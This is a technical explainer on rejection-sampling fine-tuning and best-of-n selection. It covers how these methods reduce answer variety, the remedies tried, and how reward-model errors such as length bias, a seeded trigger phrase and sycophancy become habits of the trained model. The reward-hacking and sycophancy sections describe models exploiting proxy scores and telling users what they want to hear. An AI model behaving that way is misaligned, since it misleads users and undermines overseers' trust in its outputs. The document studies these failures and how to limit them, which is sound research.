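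Average pass@n over many problems depends on how success rates vary between problems. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 50% but very different pass@8 scores. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@8 of 50%. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) connects this to the variety of answers, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer per problem is either almost always right or almost always wrong on each problem.

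### Why a common method crowds out a rare one

Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 80% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and both always give the correct answer. Filtering for correctness doesn't change this ratio, and neither does imitating the kept answers exactly, so any loss of variety must come from another part of the process.

One possible cause is a scorer that tends to give the first method higher scores, since best-of-n amplifies any trait that raises the score. Even a small difference in average score has a noticeable effect. The table assumes that scores within each method have a standard deviation of 1 and that the first method averages half a point more.

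Low temperature also reduces the variety of answers. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a single token determines which of two methods an answer uses, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1/T}$ to 1, or about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 0.7.

| Training data | Share using the second method |
|---|---|
| All correct answers, temperature 1 | 20% |
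| All correct answers, temperature 0.7 | 12% |
| The same, after a second round at 0.7 | 6% |
| Best of 16, scorer mildly prefers the first method | 9% |
| Best of 4, scorer always prefers the first method | 0.2% |

Keeping only a few answers per prompt can also remove a method by chance. If the second method has a 20% share and four answers are kept per prompt, 41% of prompts will have no example of it. Its share across many prompts is still 20%, so a model that generalizes between them may lose no variety. But if the model reproduces each prompt's N kept answers exactly, the chance that two new answers use different methods is multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average, which lowers it from 32% to 24% for N = 4. Further rounds reduce variety more, because a method that has disappeared can't return.

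Dang and colleagues prove that variety can disappear entirely in a simplified learner that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. Under REINFORCE and GRPO, with small enough steps and no KL penalty, the learner almost surely ends up choosing a single good option every time. Training reinforces whichever good option happens to be chosen more often early on, which makes that option still more likely to be chosen. With a KL penalty toward the starting model, REINFORCE instead settles on the starting model's proportions among the good options, so the penalty can preserve existing variety but cannot add to it.

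Wrong answers introduce a bias that doesn't depend on luck. Suppose the model uses the first method 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and gets the remaining 50% wrong. Give each option one adjustable number, θ, and turn these numbers into probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax. Training on the correct answers in small steps, with fresh samples for each, then changes a correct option's number by an amount proportional to

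$$p_i \times p_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first method's number rises four times as fast because it appears four times as often among the kept samples. When wrong answers have fallen to 5%, the ratio between the methods is about 14 to 1. The second method's share has fallen from 10% to about 6.5%, even though its answers were always correct. Imitating one fixed batch exactly would have doubled that share to 20%. In a real network the methods share weights, so the figures will differ, but *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar tendency in its theoretical model of reinforcement learning, in which the more likely a correct answer was at the start, the more likely training is to reinforce it.

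### The squeezing effect

In November 2025, Bu, Huang and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to multi-step reasoning in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*. They represent a solution as a path from a question to an answer, where each step is a logical statement. Easy paths contain only steps the pretrained model takes often, while hard paths contain at least one step it rarely takes. Some questions can be solved only by a hard path.

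Their main theorem covers RAFT along with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, all without a KL penalty. With enough training, the probability of every hard path falls below any chosen level, so the model fails on the questions that need one. They call this the squeezing effect.

The theorem assumes that a path's chance of being correct for a random question is proportional to how often the model takes it, so common paths earn more reward by construction, unlike in the two-method example. The formula for RAFT is also unusual because it treats the sampling distribution as something the gradient can change. Developers normally treat the kept samples as fixed data, which gives the REINFORCE update instead. The theorem also covers REINFORCE, so the conclusion still holds under the theorem's assumptions.

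Bu and colleagues also simulated a small network of paths with two tasks, and trained on the first. These are the shares of paths that the model generated for that task:

| Method | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Reinforcement learning that discards already likely paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
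| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

RAFT made the model far more reliable but removed most of the hard paths. On the second task, which used some of the same steps, it also cut the share of valid paths from 21% to 3%. The last two methods doubled the share of hard paths but left a third or more of the output invalid. Bu and colleagues don't claim that the results apply directly to large language models.

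### What happened in real models

The original RAFT experiments offer some evidence against inevitable narrowing. Dong and colleagues varied the sampling temperature and the number of samples, K, and then tested all the trained models with the same generation settings:

| Model | Average reward | Distinct-2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 0.250 | 145 |
| Temperature 0.7, K = 8 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 161 |
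| Temperature 0.85, K = 8 | 2.18 | 0.237 | 158 |
| Temperature 1.0, K = 8 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 146 |
| Temperature 1.0, K = 32 | 2.29 | 0.258 | 156 |

Wording became less varied at a temperature of 0.7 and more varied at 1.0. Longer answers may explain part of the drop at 0.7, but the model in the last row also wrote longer answers, and the variety of its wording stayed above the starting value. Raising K from 8 to 32 more than made up for the reward lost at the higher temperature, but lengthened the training run from about 5 hours to 7.

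These numbers come from pooling the answers to 4,608 different test prompts, so they can't show whether repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike. They also measure variety in wording, which can stay high even if the answers become more similar in meaning.

Xiong and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, their RAFT++ models, trained only on correct answers, lost entropy much faster than GRPO models did, whether they started from Qwen or Llama. The RAFT++ models' progress slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, around when their entropy settled at a low level. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the models exploring fewer reasoning paths.

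To test this, they relaxed a limit in RAFT++, which normally stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the sample. With that limit, a token at 1% can reach only 1.2% before new samples arrive, while one at 90% can reach 100%. Raising the limit to 28% gives rare tokens more room. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved results late in training, which supports their explanation.

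Rath and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school problems, chosen because the model solved each one in some but not all of eight tries. Their rejection-sampling method kept the shortest correct answer out of eight. The table compares it with GRPO, averaged over three runs of each:

| Measure | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
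| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in different final answers per problem (32 samples) | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

Much of the apparent gain in variety came from errors. Each problem has one correct answer, but wrong answers can differ, and the rejection-sampling models gave slightly more of them than the starting model did. When Rath and colleagues compared only correct solutions, distinct-3 was 0.51 for rejection sampling and 0.44 for GRPO, and cutting the solutions to equal length barely changed the gap. This is good evidence that GRPO narrowed the wording of correct solutions more than rejection sampling did, but it doesn't show that rejection sampling made the wording more varied.

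On 100 harder competition problems, the rejection-sampling models scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4. Entropy can therefore rise while a model gets worse at solving hard problems. The two studies differed in their models, problems, training lengths and the correct answers they kept, so it is unclear why entropy fell in one and rose in the other.

### Evidence from pass@k

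Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on rewritten grade-school problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@32 peaked early and then fell. In 100 samples per test question, the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the meaning of the text all became more uniform. The training solutions didn't come from the model itself, so the experiment shows what repeated training on a fixed set can do but doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

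Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, using the proof checker Lean as the verifier. The trained model did better than the starting model at pass@1 through pass@16, but worse when both had hundreds of tries. Among individual training proofs, they found that GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

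Making rare proofs more likely helps most when the model gets many tries. If a model solves a problem once in 512 tries, raising its success rate by a fifth adds only 0.04 percentage points to pass@1 but about 7 points to pass@512. If it solves the problem half the time, the same relative increase adds 10 points to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@512.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't always reduce pass@k. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) used programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 tries. Fine-tuning on the correct answers from four ordinary samples per problem did not improve pass@64 on two outside benchmarks, where it stayed at 5.2%. On test problems from the same source as the training data, pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%.

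Comparing pass@k only between trained models can also be misleading. On Rath and colleagues' harder problems, GRPO beat rejection sampling at pass@1 because it lost less ability, and neither method did better than the starting model. Pass@k can also miss differences in how solutions are written. On the grade-school problems, two methods had nearly identical pass@8 and pass@32 scores, although their correct solutions differed clearly in wording.

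### Keeping one example of each method

The most direct remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the kept answers. In the two-method example, eight samples include the second method at least once 83% of the time. Keeping one example of each method found would raise the second method's share of the training data from 20% to about 45%.

Yuan and colleagues did this with their equation lists. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question, removed wrong ones, and kept one solution for each distinct list. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set:

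| Model that wrote the samples | Temperature | Correct solutions per question | Distinct paths per question | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% → 41.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.7 | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.7 | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% → 54.5% |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.0 | 82.4 | 4.77 | – |

The largest model wrote the most correct solutions but found the fewest distinct paths, and training on those solutions didn't help it. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training questions. Raising its temperature to 1.0 only slightly reduced the number of correct solutions and increased the number of distinct paths by 70%, but they didn't report training on the solutions sampled at that temperature.

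Removing duplicates gave similar accuracy to keeping them all, and did better for three of the four models tested. It also made training much faster, since it cut the number of solutions per question from about 53 to 5 for the smallest model. These results support removing duplicates mainly as a way to save computation. They don't show how much variety the trained models kept, because success was measured by accuracy.

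Doubling the number of samples from 50 to 100 increased LLaMA-7B's distinct paths by only a third, from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling 100 samples from each of four models gave 12.84, whereas 400 samples from one model would give only about nine if its count kept growing by a third with each doubling. Fine-tuning on the pooled data brought LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%, 7.6 points higher than fine-tuning on its own samples, although the larger number of samples contributed to the gain.

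Karouzos and colleagues found a related pattern in two versions of Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The first, trained on reasoning written by two teacher models, had 62% less variety of meaning than the base model. The second was trained on broader data from several sources and was 38% below the base model, even though its training started from the first version. The datasets differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the sources of training answers matter as well as the filter.

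Whether a filter increases variety also depends on what it measures. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a Llama model on its own texts and tested two filters. Favoring texts with little internal repetition gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences than random selection, but favoring texts with high token entropy under the model gave no significant improvement.

### Asking for different approaches

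Removing duplicates works only if sampling produces different methods. Gurung and colleagues therefore had the model plan several approaches before writing solutions. In one version it listed approaches with estimated probabilities, and in another it built a decision tree and chose different branches. The model then wrote a solution for each approach, following it as a hidden instruction. A filter discarded solutions that mentioned the instruction.

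With four tries at each of 1,833 hard programming problems, the tree version solved 155, compared with 42 for ordinary sampling and 60 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5. The next table shows how models trained on the samples performed on hard problems from the two outside benchmarks:

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
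| Correct answers, 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers, 64 samples at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct answers, 4 tree samples | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Wrong answers only, 4 tree samples | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |

Planned variety helped much more than a higher temperature and 16 times as many samples. The list version did slightly better, with a pass@64 of 17.5%. Both also improved pass@1, so the extra variety didn't reduce accuracy on these problems.

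Dataset size may explain part of the success of training on wrong answers. The model failed nearly all its attempts, so there were probably far more wrong answers than correct ones to train on. A second experiment, on planning the next passage of a story, used datasets of equal size. A plan succeeded if it made the real passage at least 10% more predictable for a language model. In eight tries, the model trained on the worst tree-based plans found a successful one for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% for the model trained on good ordinary plans and 10.6% for the one trained on good tree-based plans. Varied approaches still helped at equal size, but correctness mattered more, since training on good tree-based plans instead of the worst ones added 3.1 percentage points, compared with the 0.7-point gap between the first two models.

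### Giving rare correct answers more weight

He et al. changed the reward to favor unlikely proofs. A correct proof loses about a quarter of its reward if it is the most likely of the model's 32 attempts at a theorem, and almost nothing if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs still get no reward.

Over one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the unchanged starting model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. The new reward improved results with many tries but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. With it, the number of different proofs fell at first and later recovered, while in the other runs it kept falling.

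The best version also used a stronger KL penalty and two training passes over each batch. The penalty alone stopped the decline at high numbers of tries but improved little on the starting model. The second pass helped even without the new reward, because the likely proofs soon reached the limit on how far one batch could raise their probability, so later steps worked on rare ones.

The same idea could apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning by giving unlikely correct answers a larger weight in the loss. This depends on a reliable verifier. Lean checks every step of a proof, but if the verifier checks only the final answer, unusual reasoning that reached the right number by accident would also get extra weight.

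### Learning from rejected answers

Training a model away from rejected answers can help preserve variety. *CoRPO* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which training only by penalizing wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training only by reinforcing correct ones reduced variety. As explained earlier, such differences come from small batches and reused samples. Reinforcing one correct answer takes probability from all other answers, including correct methods missing from the batch, while penalizing one wrong answer spreads its probability over all the alternatives.

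Wrong answers help training more on some prompts than on others. Plain Reinforce improved significantly when Xiong and colleagues removed prompts with no correct sample. They then also removed prompts with only correct samples, and this version averaged 56.4% on the Qwen model, against 56.3% for GRPO. Its entropy was also more stable. Penalizing wrong answers seems most useful when the same prompt has a correct answer that can gain the probability they lose.

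In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) train on some of the rejected answers instead of discarding them all. Each training example combines selected wrong attempts, prompts to reflect and a correct solution, with more wrong attempts for questions that produce frequent and varied errors. The method outperformed ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on several mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems. These gains are in accuracy, which better error correction can raise without increasing the number of solution methods.

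### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

Dang and colleagues recovered lost variety without changing the data. They saved the model after the first epoch and later averaged its weights with those of the final model:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{late}}.$$

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late model and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, it scored 5 to 7% higher than the late model when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many samples. Further training with GRPO also worked better from the averaged model than from an early or a late checkpoint.

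Raising the temperature at inference made answers more varied but less accurate, and pass@k never reached that of the averaged model. Averaging needs no new samples and no extra compute at inference, so it is easy to test. Most of the experiments used models with 2 billion parameters or fewer. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader reasoning dataset, the original problem was milder. Pass@k kept rising, but more slowly, and averaging still improved it.

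## How a reward model's errors become the trained model's habits

A reward model sometimes scores a bad answer above a good one, and best-of-n is more likely to keep an answer whose score is too high. The damage depends on how much the proxy reward (the score used for selection) differs from the true reward (the quality it is meant to measure).

In the simplest case, the proxy is the true reward plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with equal variance. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it raises the proxy by 2.5. Half of the proxy's variance comes from error, so half of the increase does too, and the true reward rises by only 1.25, compared with 1.77 under a perfect scorer.

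Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. Measured from their averages, an answer with proxy reward s has an expected true reward of

$$\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(error)}} \times s.$$

A reward model's errors can realistically have as much variance as the true quality of the answers. A model with errors this large would pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, which is about how often Dong and colleagues' smaller reward model agrees with human preferences. The comparison is rough because human judgments are also noisy.

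In this model, extra samples always improve true quality, but by less than they raise the proxy score. Choosing the best of 64 raises the proxy by 3.3 and true quality by 1.66.

### When errors are rare and large

That conclusion depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an answer scores 20 points above average. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, the most likely explanation is that each contributed 10 points. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the most likely explanation is an answer of ordinary quality with an error of about 20 points.

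*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the reward model's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true quality of the kept answers back to that of unselected ones. If the error's tail is instead light enough and true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average true quality without limit.

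The gain from best-of-n sampling can disappear if the scorer has a rare flaw. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw that adds a huge bonus, of widely varying size, to its score. An answer that triggers it then outscores every answer that doesn't, though its true quality is average.

| Samples (n) | Chance that a flawed answer wins | True gain (standard deviations) |
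|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.19 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.17 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.06 |

The reward model's flaw hardly matters at n = 16, but by n = 4,096 it has cancelled almost all the benefit of selection, even though the proxy reward is at its highest.

Limiting the KL divergence from the original model doesn't rule out learning to exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average proxy reward with almost no divergence. If answers that score t make up a fraction c/t of its output, they add about c to the average. As t grows, these answers become so rare that the divergence shrinks toward zero.

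The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The result for 30,000 strings of random tokens was ambiguous. When they searched for token sequences that exploit the reward model, they found only modest scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write. These results are mildly reassuring for small n. But the tests measured the scores, not the errors in them, and the favorable theorem requires errors that are independent of quality, which they consider unlikely in practice.

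### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization means raising the proxy so far that the true reward falls. Human ratings are too expensive for measuring this in detail, so Gao and colleagues put a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

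$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions were then tested with n up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. β was smaller for larger reward models, so the gold reward of the answers they selected fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the loss to random noise and β as reflecting answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not beyond a length that the data rarely contain. Independent normal noise can't make the gold reward fall, so the decline must have another cause.

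More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter answer-writing model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in, but it has the same architecture as the proxies, and any error they share with it counts as quality. Real over-optimization could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest.

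*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fit these methods' win rates as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit in the divergence. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

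*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves how bad the worst case can be. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers, there are cases where best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least about

$$0.17\,\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The construction puts a large error on a rare answer. An error of size s on an answer with probability 3/N adds only 3s²/N to the mean squared error, so for a fixed ε, s can grow in proportion to √N. The answer still appears among the N samples more than 95% of the time. Most reward models presumably don't have errors placed this badly, but the proof shows why good average accuracy on ordinary samples guarantees little when N is large.

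### More samples on hard prompts

A minimum score is supposed to keep bad winners out of the training set, but it becomes less reliable as n grows. Suppose every answer the model can give to a prompt is unacceptable, and each sample independently has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above the minimum. The best of 16 samples then has a 56% chance of getting through, and the best of 32 has an 81% chance.

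Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, derived this effect for prompts where good answers are rare and N is too small to find them. They also measured false acceptances, which are winners that the reward model wrongly scored as acceptable. Their reward model learned from comparisons in which a simulated annotator could reject both answers, so a score of zero marked the boundary of acceptability. A small Gemma model continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 1,000 test prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, while the average true reward improved.

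Those counts cover all the test prompts, so the claim about hard prompts rests mainly on the derivation. The task is also much simpler than chat. Even so, the result shows that an average can rise while the number of bad examples with passing scores grows.

Their remedy is to raise the minimum with the number of samples, from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32. The system draws 16 answers, stops if the best one is above the minimum for 16, and otherwise draws 16 more and applies the minimum for 32. If nothing passes, it can decline to answer. This reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63 and lowered the average true reward only from 0.486 to 0.466. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, declining to answer would mean leaving the prompt out, which would reduce prompt coverage.

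### From a selection error to a habit

A reward model's systematic errors are more likely than its random errors to become habits of the trained model. Random errors might favor a concise answer to one prompt and a rambling answer to the next. The selected answers are somewhat worse as a result, but the errors don't give them a shared trait for the model to learn. This probably helps explain why random noise did so little harm in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Systematic errors favor the same trait on thousands of prompts, so fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce it.

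Once the model has learned a trait the reward model favored, it keeps producing that trait without the reward model. A developer who finds a flaw in a reward model used only at inference can quickly replace the reward model, but a flaw in the trained weights takes more training to remove. The trait can also spread to prompts where the reward model never favored it. For example, if the reward model favors bulleted lists in responses to requests for instructions, the trained model may start using bullet points in condolence letters.

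The next round samples from the trained model. If a model imitated its selected answers exactly, two rounds of best-of-16 would equal one round of best-of-256. In the toy example, the second round would raise the share of flawed answers from 1.6% to 23%. Correcting the reward model after that may not remove a bad trait, because the reward model can only choose among the answers in the pool. When 99% of answers have the trait, all 16 samples for a prompt have it 85% of the time.

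Dong and colleagues saw this happen in an early version of their RAFT experiments. Their reward model wrongly favored answers containing emoji and the "#" symbol, and the language model quickly began scattering both at random through its answers. They noticed the problem because the diversity of the selected data was falling fast. They fixed it by filtering the selected data again, either removing the symbols from the answers or deleting those answers.

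The repair was simple because RAFT stores its training examples before using them. Deleting an answer is in one respect safer than removing its emoji, because an answer that won because of its emoji may be mediocre without them. A developer who removes the emoji should also score the answer again and check that it still wins. Dong and colleagues don't compare the two fixes or report how many samples they removed.

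They also tested over-optimization directly, with reward models of three sizes. The largest, built on Open-LLaMA (3 billion parameters), served as the gold standard. The proxies were built on GPT-2 (124 million) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They ran RAFT with the best of 16 answers per prompt and compared it with PPO, recording the proxy and gold rewards during training.

With both RAFT and PPO, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising or leveled off. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both rewards, but its gold reward then dropped sharply. With the GPT-Neo proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller. The drop usually began when the proxy reward slowed or stopped rising, so Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early.

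This experiment is the most direct evidence that rejection-sampling fine-tuning over-optimizes, because it trained a model on the selected answers instead of just picking them. But it is an initial study, and its gold model matches human preferences only about three-quarters of the time.

### Length and flattery

Favoring longer answers is the best-documented systematic error in reward models. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Singhal and colleagues (2023) on how models exploit human raters' preference for longer answers. In the 700,000 public preference pairs used in *RRM*, the longer answer was preferred about 60% of the time. A reward model could therefore get about 60% of the pairs right by always choosing the longer answer.

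They tried to remove this shortcut by adding comparisons with answers to other prompts. An answer to the right prompt always beats an answer to a different one, and two answers to the wrong prompt tie. A long answer now loses if it is off topic, so the reward model has to read the prompt. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the expanded data, then used both to select answers from Gemma-2-9b-it. A language model judged the winners against GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's own preference for long answers:

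| Reward model and samples | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, best of 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Original, best of 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Expanded data, best of 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Expanded data, best of 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

The original reward model picked answers about 70% longer. Going from 8 samples to 64 added 3.7 points to its length-controlled win rate, compared with 15.1 points for the other reward model, so extra samples help far more with a better scorer. The winning answers didn't get longer between 8 and 64 samples, although they would have if the correlation between length and score were constant. Perhaps extra length raises the score less when answers are already very long.

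The bias also carried over into training. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best and worst of five answers per prompt, then trained a model on those pairs with DPO. The model trained using the original reward model wrote answers averaging 2,416 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 33.5%, while the model trained using the other reward model averaged 1,723 characters and won 52.5%. DPO also learns from the rejected answers, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning might pick up the bias to a different degree.

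Balancing the lengths in the training data doesn't always remove length bias. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained reward models for images and text to prefer a real caption to a copy with an altered detail. In two-thirds of the pairs, both captions had exactly the same length. On a benchmark category where scores depended heavily on length, the 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8% of the comparisons right, while the 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. The correlation between length and score had opposite signs in the two models, even though they were trained with the same recipe.

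A reward model can also learn to favor answers that contain a particular phrase. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the reward model's training data, then added it at random to sampled answers. The ordinary reward model selected more answers with the phrase than the one trained on expanded data.

Liu and colleagues also mention sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose users state a mistaken belief and 30% of the model's answers agree with it. If agreement raises the average score by half a standard deviation, about 50% of best-of-16 winners and 58% of best-of-64 winners agree with the mistake. Sycophancy is harder to spot than emoji because an agreeable answer can be well written, varied and of normal length. To find it, developers need prompts in which they know the user is wrong.

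### Limiting the damage

**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and rank answers by their average or lowest score. Averaging reduces errors that the models don't have in common. In the example at the start of this section, averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the true gain of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.61. But if half of the error variance is common to all five, the gain is only 1.40, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.44. Reward models trained on the same preference data will tend to learn the same preference for length. Summarizing earlier studies, Liu and colleagues note that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

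Reducing n often lowers the gold reward only slightly. If the gold reward peaks at n = 1,000, best-of-16 achieves 80% of the maximum gain and best-of-64 achieves 93%, according to Gao and colleagues' curve. The curve is flat near its peak, so finding the exact optimum isn't very important. But a small n doesn't protect against a strong, common bias. In the earlier example, a trait rose from 10% to 81% at n = 16.

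**Regularized selection.** This means ranking answers by more than the reward. Dong and colleagues tested the score

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

which demotes answers that have become much more likely since training began. In the first round the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero and can't prevent an initial mistake. With the best of eight answers, the strongest penalty kept the model closer to its starting point and reduced the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. The variety of wording hardly changed. They measured the reward with the same model that selected the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty improved true quality.

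Gao and colleagues found little benefit from a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but had no measurable effect on the gold reward. It worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts how strongly to select for the reward model's score. Its HedgeTune method looks for the setting, such as the value of n, at which the true reward peaks. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and, when rewards are uniformly distributed, comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence from the original model. In the paper's experiments, hedging did significantly better than standard best-of-n with little extra computation. But finding the peak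 requires some measure of true quality, so developers still need human ratings or another trusted check.

The most useful way to inspect the kept data is to compare the selected answers with random answers to the same prompts. Comparing their length, formatting, symbols and common phrases shows which traits selection amplifies before the model learns them. With 10,000 prompts, a trait that occurs in 1% of random answers has a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a rise to 2% is easy to see. Selection should also amplify good traits, so a person still has to read answers with and without a trait to judge whether it is good or bad. The comparison reveals a lot for little work, and being able to make it is one of the main practical advantages of rejection sampling over training methods that discard their samples immediately.

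### Choosing a reward model by benchmark

All of these measures work better with an accurate reward model, and developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, test whether it gives similar scores to equally good answers. Strong preferences among those answers would reduce variety without improving quality.

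Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and average performance on the tasks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-n, but a high correlation is easier to get with such a wide range of models. The correlation may be lower among the leading few, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

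Benchmark scores were poor predictors of PPO results. Among 17 reward models, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar results. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the model in training had different starting points, such as Llama Instruct and Tulu, even though both are fine-tunes of the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore produced weak trained models.

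Malik and colleagues didn't test rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Its first round uses the reward model exactly as best-of-n does, so the higher best-of-n correlation should be the better guide there. As the answers move away from the original model's in later rounds, the PPO results become more relevant.

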